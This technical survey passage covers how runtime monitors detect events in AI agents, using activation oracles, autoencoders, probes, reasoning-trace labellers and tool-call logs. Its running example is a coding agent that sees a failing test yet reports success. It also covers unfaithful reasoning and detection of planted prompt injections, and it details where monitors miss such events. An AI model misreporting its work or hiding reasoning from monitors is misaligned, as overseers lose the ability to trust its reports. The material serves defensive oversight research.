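An activation oracle is a copy of the monitored model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The software adds one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

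h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Its training used about a million examples, which covered questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the text before or after the recorded activations. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When a model hinted at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, against 52%. These tests are hard, but an event detector with such error rates would be unusable.

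An oracle can also give a score for a yes-or-no event. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores of the two answer words. Because the order of the options can bias the answer, the paper asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. An engineer could ask "Has a test failed or passed?" the same way.

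*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains an encoder to compress activations into a readable layer with only a few active concepts, and a decoder to predict the upcoming text from those concepts. An extra term in the training objective keeps concepts from going unused.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no question. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation z, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector ẑ. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

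−2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

which is highest, at zero, when the two vectors point in the same direction. The paper also found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model with little loss in reconstruction, so a small update need not mean training a new one.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are attractive mainly because their outputs are readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of older tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". Anthropic's researchers already use NLAs to audit models before release. However, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) says that NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript.

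### Whether the descriptions are true

The reward for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) depends on how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original activation, not on whether the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about three Claude models' NLAs, whose reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. A false description can receive a good reward if it leads the reconstructor to the right vector.

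Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) separates true descriptions of an activation from false ones. He treated the NLA's own description as true and used the reconstructor to judge whether it or a rival description was closer to the real activation. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Against versions edited to make a single claim false, it won only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 cases the standard error was 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with guessing.

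Unlike any human reader, the judge could compare each account with the activation itself. The test covers only one released NLA and claims that could be checked against the conversation. Still, event f depends on this kind of distinction. "The tests passed after one failure" and "the tests failed after one pass" are about the same subject but differ in the one fact the monitor needs.

A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how a decoder can rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If asked whether a test has failed, such a decoder could find the word "FAILED" in its reconstruction of the output the agent has just read. It would be right in most runs but would add nothing to a text filter, and it would wrongly report a failure when the agent reads the old bug report that contains "test failed". A negative answer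 is no more reliable, because the oracle may fail to report something the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts.

There is also evidence that decoders do read some information from activations. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the historical period of a book extract, the native language of an essay's writer or the age group of a blogger. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it saw NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text. The descriptions contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger text monitor might have made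 the NLA unnecessary.

Another of their tests resembles the running example. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without saying so. Some NLA descriptions of passages from those runs contained phrases such as "mock license records". But the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA. They had less success detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped with that.

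A short final phase of training reduced the number of false claims. In this phase, a language model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could refute. Longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. The method also cannot check claims about the model's own processing, which are the claims that would justify reading activations. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration, carries a warning that the explanations can be incorrect. An NLA is therefore better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to supplying event f.

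### From tokens to steps

The test rule refers to steps such as a test run or a report, but a probe or an SAE produces values for every token. A single step may contain several hundred tokens, and Der and colleagues note that features for broad concepts often fire at scattered tokens.

The engineer must choose how to combine a feature's values across the tokens in a step. Suppose that over a 200-token step one feature has the value 8 at four tokens and 0 elsewhere, while another has the value 0.5 throughout. The first has the lower average (0.16 against 0.5) but the higher maximum (8 against 0.5), so averaging can hide a brief, strong activation. However, the maximum is more sensitive to isolated errors. If a detector fires wrongly on one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will fire wrongly at least once in about 18% of 200-token steps.

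When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations before passing them to an NLA, wider averages made the secret word in a guessing game harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. Signs of an invented result were spread throughout the invented passage, so widening the window made them easier to detect until it extended beyond that passage.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual SAE training objective treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token. But in real models, the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. The paper's method splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new. Three other designs instead change how the features behave over time.

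**Temporal SAEs.** Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a term to the training objective for them. Let z_t be the high-level features at token t, and s the cosine similarity between two vectors. The main part of the term is

−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}^{(j)}) ]

where j runs over all the texts in the training batch. The term is small when the features resemble those at the previous token of the same text and differ from those in other texts. Probes for a passage's subject worked better on these features than on those of ordinary SAEs, with little or no loss on grammar. The design has a cost, though. In a later comparison by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 75% of a temporal SAE's features were in use on the model Gemma-2-2B,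 against 92% for an ordinary one.

**Persistent SAEs.** Luo and colleagues add no new term. They give each feature j a memory, h_j, and make the SAE rebuild the activation from the memories instead of from the current feature values a_j:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Training sets each λ_j between 0 and 0.999, raising it where memory improves reconstruction. Without new input, a memory halves in 69 tokens at λ = 0.99 and in 693 at λ = 0.999. The SAE reproduced activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Most of its features were fast, but the slowest 1% tracked a passage's subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels.

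Luo and colleagues then tried to detect instructions that an attacker had planted in emails, web pages or tool results. They used only runs in which the agent had not carried out the attack, so that its actions would not reveal the planted instructions. They trained a probe at the last token of the suspect passage and tested it without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the passage itself, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, where the slow features retained a clearer signal.

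The activations came from Gemma-2-2B processing transcripts written by Llama-3.3-70B, so the probe measured a second model's response to the text, not the agent's own internals. The comparison also favoured the representation with a built-in memory, but a monitor whose rule uses "since" or "once" can already store one bit when a fast detector fires at the planted passage.

A slow signal can cause false alarms when it is used to detect event f. Suppose a memory with λ = 0.99 has the value 1.0 when the agent registers a failure, and the detector's threshold is 0.5. If the agent fixes the fault and gets a passing run 60 tokens later, the memory is still at 0.55, so the detector fires again after the pass. The monitor then receives {f}, {p}, {f}, {r} and flags an honest report.

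Der and colleagues train **turn-averaged SAEs** on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, without changing the training objective. For a turn in which the model answered a number puzzle wrongly, the turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE's features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Across 2,000 turns, a language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as the more complete description in 87.9% of comparisons. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features, against 95.0% with the highest values of ordinary features. Averaging keeps the general character of a turn but loses details such as a single line of error output.

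Der and colleagues also fed averages into an SAE trained on single tokens. Its reconstruction error was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. A detector should therefore be trained on the same kind of input it will receive in use. The team also built a nested SAE that handles both kinds of input, with errors of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens.

### A procedure for event f

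The evidence favours starting with a plain probe on raw activations. The engineer still has to decide which layer and which tokens to read, and how to turn the probe's scores into one event per step.

1. **Set the deadline.** The monitor needs f before it releases the agent's report. The useful tokens therefore run from the end of the test output to the last token before the report. An average over the agent's whole turn would include the report, and the probe might learn the wording of reports instead of the registered failure.

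2. **Collect runs with known answers.** These should include swallowed errors, genuine passes, old bug reports that mention failures, and outputs cut off before the error. Some agents in the failing runs should go on to admit the failure and others should not, or the probe may learn to detect the admission.

3. **Try a small grid.** Reasonable layers are those a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, the depths on which Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best results at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about halfway, but Bazzani and Mossing found some secret words easier to read in early layers. Four sensible positions are the last token of the test output, the first token of the agent's turn, the last token before the report, and attention pooling over everything in between. Three layers and four positions make twelve probes,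 which are cheap to train once the activations are on disk. If different layers catch different failures, the monitor can combine several, as GateWatch does, and GAVEL's use of attention outputs offers a further option.

4. **Choose on one set of runs and measure on another.** The best of twelve scores is partly luck. The second set should come from other projects and testing tools, since a probe can fail there as the living-room feature failed in French.

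5. **Plot the score token by token.** If it jumps at the error message and falls back, the monitor should use a fixed position or the maximum. If it stays high through the agent's next passage, an average is steadier. In either case the score should fall after a new passing run.

6. **Emit f at most once per test result.** It needs its own step, after any p from the tool log.

7. **Compare the probe with a text classifier that reads the same test output.** If the classifier does as well, it is the better choice, because people can check its input. If the probe catches failures that the classifier misses, the engineer can run an NLA on a few of those cases and test any explanation it suggests with new runs.

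## Extracting events from written reasoning

A monitor can also search the agent's reasoning trace for event f, which doesn't require access to activations. It first has to split the text into steps, then identify which events each step contains.

### Cutting the text into steps

The sentence is a common unit. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) treats each sentence of a response as a separate output of the model. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) allows sentences or longer reasoning steps, provided the method stays the same within a task. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for conversations, treats one user message and the model's reply as a single unit.

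The rule determines how fine the steps must be. For the test rule, the monitor can merge all the reasoning between two tool calls into one step, because f is the only one of the rule's three events that comes from the reasoning, and its position within that stretch doesn't matter. A rule such as "the agent must consider making a backup before it decides to delete a file" needs finer steps, because both events occur in the reasoning and the rule depends on their order.

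Short steps are harder to label in isolation. "So that case didn't go through" could be about a test, a payment or a legal argument. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define the event mapping, which they call the labelling function, over the whole history of inputs and outputs up to the current step.

The labeller must not use text that comes after the point it is labelling. An agent may write "the parser output looks odd" and explain three sentences later that a test has failed. Someone labelling the finished trace could mark f at the first sentence, but a live monitor would not yet have seen the explanation. In SpecGuard, each label depends only on the conversation so far, so two conversations with the same beginning get the same labels for that part. Tests on complete traces should impose the same restriction, or the results will look better than those in live use.

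### Three ways to label a sentence

Suppose the coding agent has run its tests, the script has swallowed an error, and the agent writes:

> The run finished with exit code 0. But the output has a traceback from the parser test. So that case didn't go through. No tests failed in the other modules. I'll write the summary now.

A traceback is the error report that a program prints when it crashes. The second and third sentences should therefore count as f. Here are three possible labellers:

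- **A pattern.** The monitor marks f whenever a sentence contains "fail", with any ending.
- **A small trained classifier.** Suppose training has given the word "traceback" the weight 2.4, "failed" 2.0, "didn't" 0.6 and "no" −1.5, with a bias of −1.0 and no weight for other words. The classifier turns these into a score in the same way as a probe, with a threshold of 0.5.
- **A language model with a definition.** The prompt contains the passage so far and this text: "f is true if the sentence says or implies that a test failed in the latest run. It is false if the sentence denies a failure, imagines one or recalls one from an earlier run."

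The last column of the table gives the answers that a capable model should return. They are not measured results.

| Sentence | Pattern | Small classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run finished with exit code 0. | no | no (0.27) | no |
| But the output has a traceback from the parser test. | no | yes (0.80) | yes |
| So that case didn't go through. | no | no (0.40) | yes |
| No tests failed in the other modules. | yes | no (0.38) | no |
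| I'll write the summary now. | no | no (0.27) | no |

The pattern misses both sentences about the failure and matches the one that denies a failure. If the monitor merges the passage into one step, it still records f, but only by accident. If the tests had really passed, the same pattern would match "No tests failed" and flag an honest report. Ignoring matches that follow "no" would prevent this error but would also miss "No, it failed again".

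The classifier handles the denial because "no" has a negative weight. For the same reason, it gives "No doubt about it, the parser test failed" a score of only 0.38. A classifier that takes word order into account can avoid this mistake, but it needs labelled examples of such sentences. A language model needs few examples or none, though producing each label takes far more computation than a pattern match. Its labels can also change when the provider updates the model, so the engineer should pin the version and retest after every change.

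SpecGuard uses fixed rules to label 15 hand-defined facts about a conversation, such as whether the user asks for something to be done or the assistant gives procedural detail. Li and colleagues warn that labels based on scattered surface cues become unstable when people paraphrase. They also store the text that triggered each label. A monitor for f should store this text too, because a reviewer who sees "No tests failed" beside an alert can dismiss the alert in seconds.

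### Labelling with a model and checking with logic

A language model could also read the whole log and judge whether the agent broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with having a language model label the events and a program check their order. Their method, TRAC, takes rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL) and updates them by formula progression after every step. They prove that if the labeller makes no mistakes, every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict is correct however the run continues.

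They tested both approaches on logs from agents in three simulated environments:

- **Trucks**, a logistics puzzle with 20 packages and rules such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2".
- **TextWorld**, a text-based cooking game. One rule requires the agent to examine any item in the step after taking it.
- **ScienceWorld**, a text-based science laboratory where the agent has to take a measurement with a thermometer. After opening a door, it must go through it in the next step.

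The agents had the rules but sometimes broke them. The judges received the log and the rules in English, either alone or with examples of compliance and violation. In a third version, they also received a correct list of the events at each step. TRAC received the rules as LTL formulas and used a language model only to label events.

Alamdari and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the method reports. Over 40 runs, TRAC with a language-model labeller had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with small labellers, it did better than the largest models acting as judges. The paper plots these F1 scores in a chart and gives the labellers' accuracy in figures:

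| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Qwen-7B, the smallest labeller, was within two percentage points of the best in two environments but 12 points behind in TextWorld. In Trucks, no model exceeded 0.79, so a larger labeller did not help. This may be because some events there, such as whether a given area of the truck is free, depend on many earlier actions.

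Accuracy can also hide missed events. If an event occurs at 2% of steps, a labeller that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but detects nothing. Event f is rare in most runs, so an engineer needs the labeller's recall and false-alarm rate rather than its accuracy.

Giving the judges the correct events did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled mainly with order and timing. A second experiment tested this with artificial logs of random animals, shapes, colours and numbers, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The models had to classify each log by whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

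Smaller models began to make more errors when A and B were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to near chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled this simple rule but were less accurate on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell when models had to check more rules at once or when each step described more objects. Rewriting the rules in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

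These results support using a program to check the order of events, but the comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels. A judge therefore lost points wherever its reading of an English rule differed from the formula, while TRAC could lose points only through errors in its labels. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025 without tools. A current model might do better, particularly if it could write and run a short program to check the log. Even then, the logic takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

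A larger problem for monitoring reasoning is that the labellers in these tests read lists of actions. An action such as "take knife" is much easier to label than a paragraph in which an agent considers, doubts and dismisses a possible failure. The accuracies in the table may therefore be too high for event f.

Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations. At each step, a version of the monitor sampled possible continuations and estimated the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it chose the safest of five candidate outputs, reminded the agent of the rule it was about to break, or took the next output from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

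This version resets its formula after each violation so that it can detect further ones. Resetting risks losing history that the rule still needs, a problem Ferrando warns about.

TemporalGuard, introduced by Cohen and colleagues in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026), applies a similar division of labour to conversations. According to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), TemporalGuard treats a conversation as a trace, converts the messages into yes-or-no propositions and checks them against safety policies in past-time LTL. Both TRAC and TemporalGuard work from text, not activations.

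### Confidence over the course of an answer

Reasoning text also comes with token probabilities, which a monitor can turn into a numerical signal for each step. Mao and colleagues use this signal to estimate whether an answer is correct. They define the confidence of step j as the average probability of its tokens:

s_j = (1 / L_j) Σ_k P(token k of step j | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

where L_j is the number of tokens in the step. A single average over the whole response would hide changes along the way. Instead, Mao and colleagues apply formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) to the sequence s_1, s_2, …, s_n.

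A program finds the formulas from responses whose correctness is known. It starts with simple templates, such as "confidence stays above μ from step a to step b" or "confidence exceeds μ at some point between them", and adjusts μ, a and b to best separate correct responses from incorrect ones. It then combines the most useful formulas into longer ones. This produces one set of formulas that tend to hold for correct responses and another for incorrect ones.

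The final score comes from a formula's robustness ρ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αρ + β)))

The system learns α and β during training. For a formula that indicates errors, it uses 1 − p as the score. It then takes a weighted average of the scores from all the formulas.

A small example shows what the formulas add. Suppose two answers have these step confidences:

- answer A: 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.70
- answer B: 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.72

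A and B both have an average confidence of 0.7125. Under the formula "confidence always stays above 0.6", A has a robustness of 0.40 − 0.6 = −0.2 and B has 0.70 − 0.6 = 0.1. With α = 5 and β = 0.5, A's score is 0.38 and B's is 0.73. A scores lower because its confidence drops to 0.40 at the third step, which the average doesn't reflect.

Across four reasoning benchmarks, the formulas for incorrect responses had similar structures, while those for correct responses overlapped much less. But the best thresholds varied a lot from question to question, so Mao and colleagues train another network that takes the question as input and sets the formula's numbers. This makes the method more flexible but harder to audit, because a reviewer can read the formula's structure but not the reasons for its threshold.

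The aim is better calibration, which means that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Mao and colleagues measure it in two ways. Expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Mao and colleagues report that their scores are better calibrated than those of the methods they compared against.

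Better calibration helps a user decide when to trust an answer, but it does not identify event f. An agent can write "the parser test failed" with high confidence, and its confidence can drop because two phrasings are equally good. A low score, like an alert from PrefixGuard, indicates only that the response resembles earlier unsuccessful ones.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

A perfect labeller can still miss f if the agent registers a failure but never writes about it. Kekatos and colleagues describe this as incomplete instrumentation, where the monitor's verdict is correct for the trace it receives, but the trace omits the failure.

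In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes its plan as restricted Python code. A program extracts the tool calls from the code and checks the possible paths against temporal rules before the agent runs anything. If the plan passes, an interpreter executes the same code, so the checked text determines which tools the agent can call. A reasoning trace doesn't control behaviour in this way, because no interpreter executes it and the model's next token also depends on the rest of its context, including the test output. The model can therefore act on a failure that its reasoning never mentions.

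Researchers study this problem in terms of faithfulness and monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer, and monitorable if an observer can use it to detect the behaviour of interest. A trace can omit most of what influenced the model and still be monitorable for f, as long as it mentions failing tests.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured the faithfulness of models' written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A monitor extracting the event "uses the hint" from the reasoning would therefore have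 missed most cases, however accurate its labeller was.

Evidence on monitorability is more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI monitored coding agents for making tests pass without solving the task. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions caught more cases than one that read only the actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

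These findings may not hold for newer models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Engineers therefore have to measure monitorability again for each model.

One reply to such concerns is that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute for one token. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. If harmful behaviour needs that much planning, at least some of the plan should appear in the text.

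This argument depends on the difficulty of the monitored behaviour rather than the difficulty of the task. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of two question sets. That result doesn't contradict the argument, because the hint gave the models an answer without the work of solving the question, so they had no need to write about the hint.

By that standard, the argument gives little assurance for event f, because recognising the word "FAILED" in a test output does not take pages of reasoning, as finding a bug may. An agent that tries to repair the fault will probably mention the failure, but one that goes straight to its report might not, and the test rule is meant to catch the second kind of agent. A clear statement that the latest test failed is therefore good evidence for f, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it.

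An engineer can measure how much this matters by planting failures in test runs. Suppose 200 runs contain a failure that reached the model, and the labeller finds f in 150 of them, all correctly. A person then reads the other 50 traces and finds a mention of the failure in ten. A better labeller could find f in at most 160 runs, because the reasoning in the remaining 40 doesn't mention the failure. The agent may not have registered the failure, or may have registered it without writing about it. A probe on activations could help tell these cases apart.

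## Defining the events by hand

Tool calls need much less interpretation than an agent's written reasoning, because the software has already recorded which command ran and how it ended. An engineer can write the event mapping as plain conditions. For example, event p occurs when the command is a test run and its status is "success". Conditions on internal signals can be written just as simply, but someone first has to establish what each signal means.

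### Tool calls as typed events

VIGIL, the tool-call monitor by Li and colleagues, enforces rules found in the documents of an agent's skills. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Fixed code converts every tool call into an event with four fields: the action, its named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened copy of the output. Reading a file through a shell command is recorded as the same action as reading it through a dedicated tool, so a rule about reading files doesn't have to list the ways to do it.

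Checking the order of events then only takes a search through the list. In one run, an agent turned dashcam video into a map of moving objects for a self-driving car. The rule was that the agent must validate certain intermediate results before another step uses them. The relevant events were:

1. estimate the camera's motion, with output M
2. align the video frames, using M
3. validate the finished map

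The agent validated something, but not M. For every step that uses such a result, the monitor looks for an earlier validation event whose arguments include the same value. It finds none for M, so it reports step 2.

This search relies on the list being complete. VIGIL assumes that if no validation event appears, no validation took place, which is reasonable when trusted software records every call.

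People wrote the code that produces VIGIL's events. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafts the rules from the skill's documents, and ordinary code rejects drafts that mention actions or arguments absent from the run. No part of VIGIL learns from labelled runs or reads activations.

On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and flagged 8 of 80 compliant runs. The same language model, reading the whole run as a judge, detected 48 violations and flagged 5 compliant runs. The test set favours VIGIL somewhat, since Li and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace. They also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In one of these runs, the rule required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or outdated. The agent's version check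 did not confirm a suitable version, but the agent continued.

Recall depended more on the event mapping than on the form of the rules. Removing the arguments from the events lowered recall from 95.8% to 63.9%, while removing the structured format for drafting rules lowered it only to 90.3%.

Some of the remaining errors came from the mapping and others from the rules. One agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file, though the rule required an integrity check in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so the monitor recorded one call and detected no violation. In another run, the document restricted bulk calendar changes, but the drafted rule left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that moved a single appointment.

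More detailed tool events would not show whether event f occurred, because two agents can receive the same output even if only one of them registers the failure.

### Hand-made states with learned probabilities

Hand-written conditions can also describe a situation instead of a single action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict violations. A domain expert writes a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state. The expert also says which states are unsafe and which transitions are impossible.

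ProbGuard estimates the probabilities of moving between states from recorded runs. In the stove example, the agent moved from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" 31 times out of 184, giving an estimate of 31/184, or about 17%. A transition that is possible but never observed would get a probability of zero. To avoid this, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every permitted transition. If a state has 28 recorded departures and four permitted successors, a successor that never occurred gets 1/32, or about 3%.

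The monitor then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state. Suppose at each step the agent has a 10% chance of entering an unsafe state, a 40% chance of finishing safely and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The probability of ending up unsafe is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so the probability of staying safe is 0.8. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 does nothing, while one with a threshold of 0.9 intervenes.

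Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent running GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

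The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the work. Warnings gave a much better compromise.

In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but only with a threshold of 0.7, which also caused an alarm on every safe run. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead across seven scenarios. The driving system combined neural networks with hand-written code and was not a language model.

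ProbGuard can give a statistical guarantee on its probabilities, but the driving models need between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for this. The guarantee also takes the expert's states as given. All situations in the same state get the same risk, whatever led to them. If nobody wrote a condition for "the model has registered a failure", an agent about to report success gets the same risk whether or not it has registered a failure. Such a condition would need a signal from inside the model, because ProbGuard reads the state of the environment.

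### Conditions on SAE features

The obvious way to write one is to search the descriptions of SAE features for relevant ones and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose an engineer finds three:

- A, "error messages", with a threshold of 3.0
- B, "software tests", with a threshold of 2.0
- C, "quotations from older documents", with a threshold of 1.5

The engineer defines f as "A and B and not C", where each letter means that the corresponding feature exceeds its threshold. C is meant to exclude old bug reports. The coding agent then reads test output containing "Traceback in parser test:". The values below are invented.

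| Token | A | B | C | A and B and not C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| back | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | no |
| in | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no |
| parser | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | no |
| test | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | no |
| : | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | no |

A fires on the first two tokens and B on the last two, so the condition is never true at any single token. If the engineer first takes each feature's maximum over the six tokens, the values for A, B and C are 5.2, 3.6 and 0.1, and f occurs. For an old bug report with maxima of 4.6, 3.9 and 2.8, C prevents f from occurring, as intended.

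A wider window causes other errors. If the output has a network error in its first line and "14 tests passed" in its last, A and B would both fire, and the monitor would record a failure that did not happen. If the agent reads an old bug report and a new failure in the same step, C stops the monitor from recording the new failure. The engineer can shorten the window to ten tokens or require C to fire close to A.

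Each condition added with "and" makes the definition miss more real failures. If A, B and "not C" each hold on 90% of real failures, independently of each other, all three hold on only 73%. Adding alternatives with "or" catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. If two features each catch 40% of failures, independently of each other, together they catch 64%. If each also fires wrongly on 1% of other steps, the pair does so on about 2%.

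This arithmetic doesn't help if a feature's description is wrong, like the one Kantamneni and colleagues found on a feature for Italian subjects. The engineer needs a record, made without looking at the features, of when the event occurred.

### Physical events as a check on features

Robots provide such a record, because sensors and simulators show when a gripper closes or a bowl leaves the table. Two studies use these records to examine features inside vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that change when physical events occur. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a method that names features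 after physical facts and then monitors them while the robot works.

| | Set by people | Fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | how to find key moments in the arm's path, settings for grouping them, the patterns a feature should follow | the SAEs, the groups of events, the ranking of features |
| Ahmed and colleagues | the list of concepts, the code that labels them, the standards a name must meet | the SAEs, the concept and threshold for each feature, the alarm |

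Jin and colleagues begin with the path of the robot's hand. A program picks the fewest points such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path, and these points mark moments like a grasp or a release. Another program groups similar moments from different runs of a task, based on the camera image, arm position and progress so far. A vision-language model labels some of the groups with a short phrase, but only to help people read the results.

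The program then scores each feature on how well it follows one of three patterns around an event: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. For a pulse over five time steps, the pattern is (1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3). Subtracting its mean of 0.6 gives roughly (−0.27, 0.07, 0.40, 0.07, −0.27), which the program scales to length 1. A feature with the values (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) scores about 2.4, while a feature that stays at 5 scores 0. The scores therefore favour features that change at the event over features that are merely active.

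In OpenVLA, one of the two policies tested, setting a top-scoring feature to zero lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, averaged over the top five features. Zeroing features chosen for high activity near events lowered it only to 63.8%, and zeroing randomly chosen features left it nearly unchanged at 68.7%.

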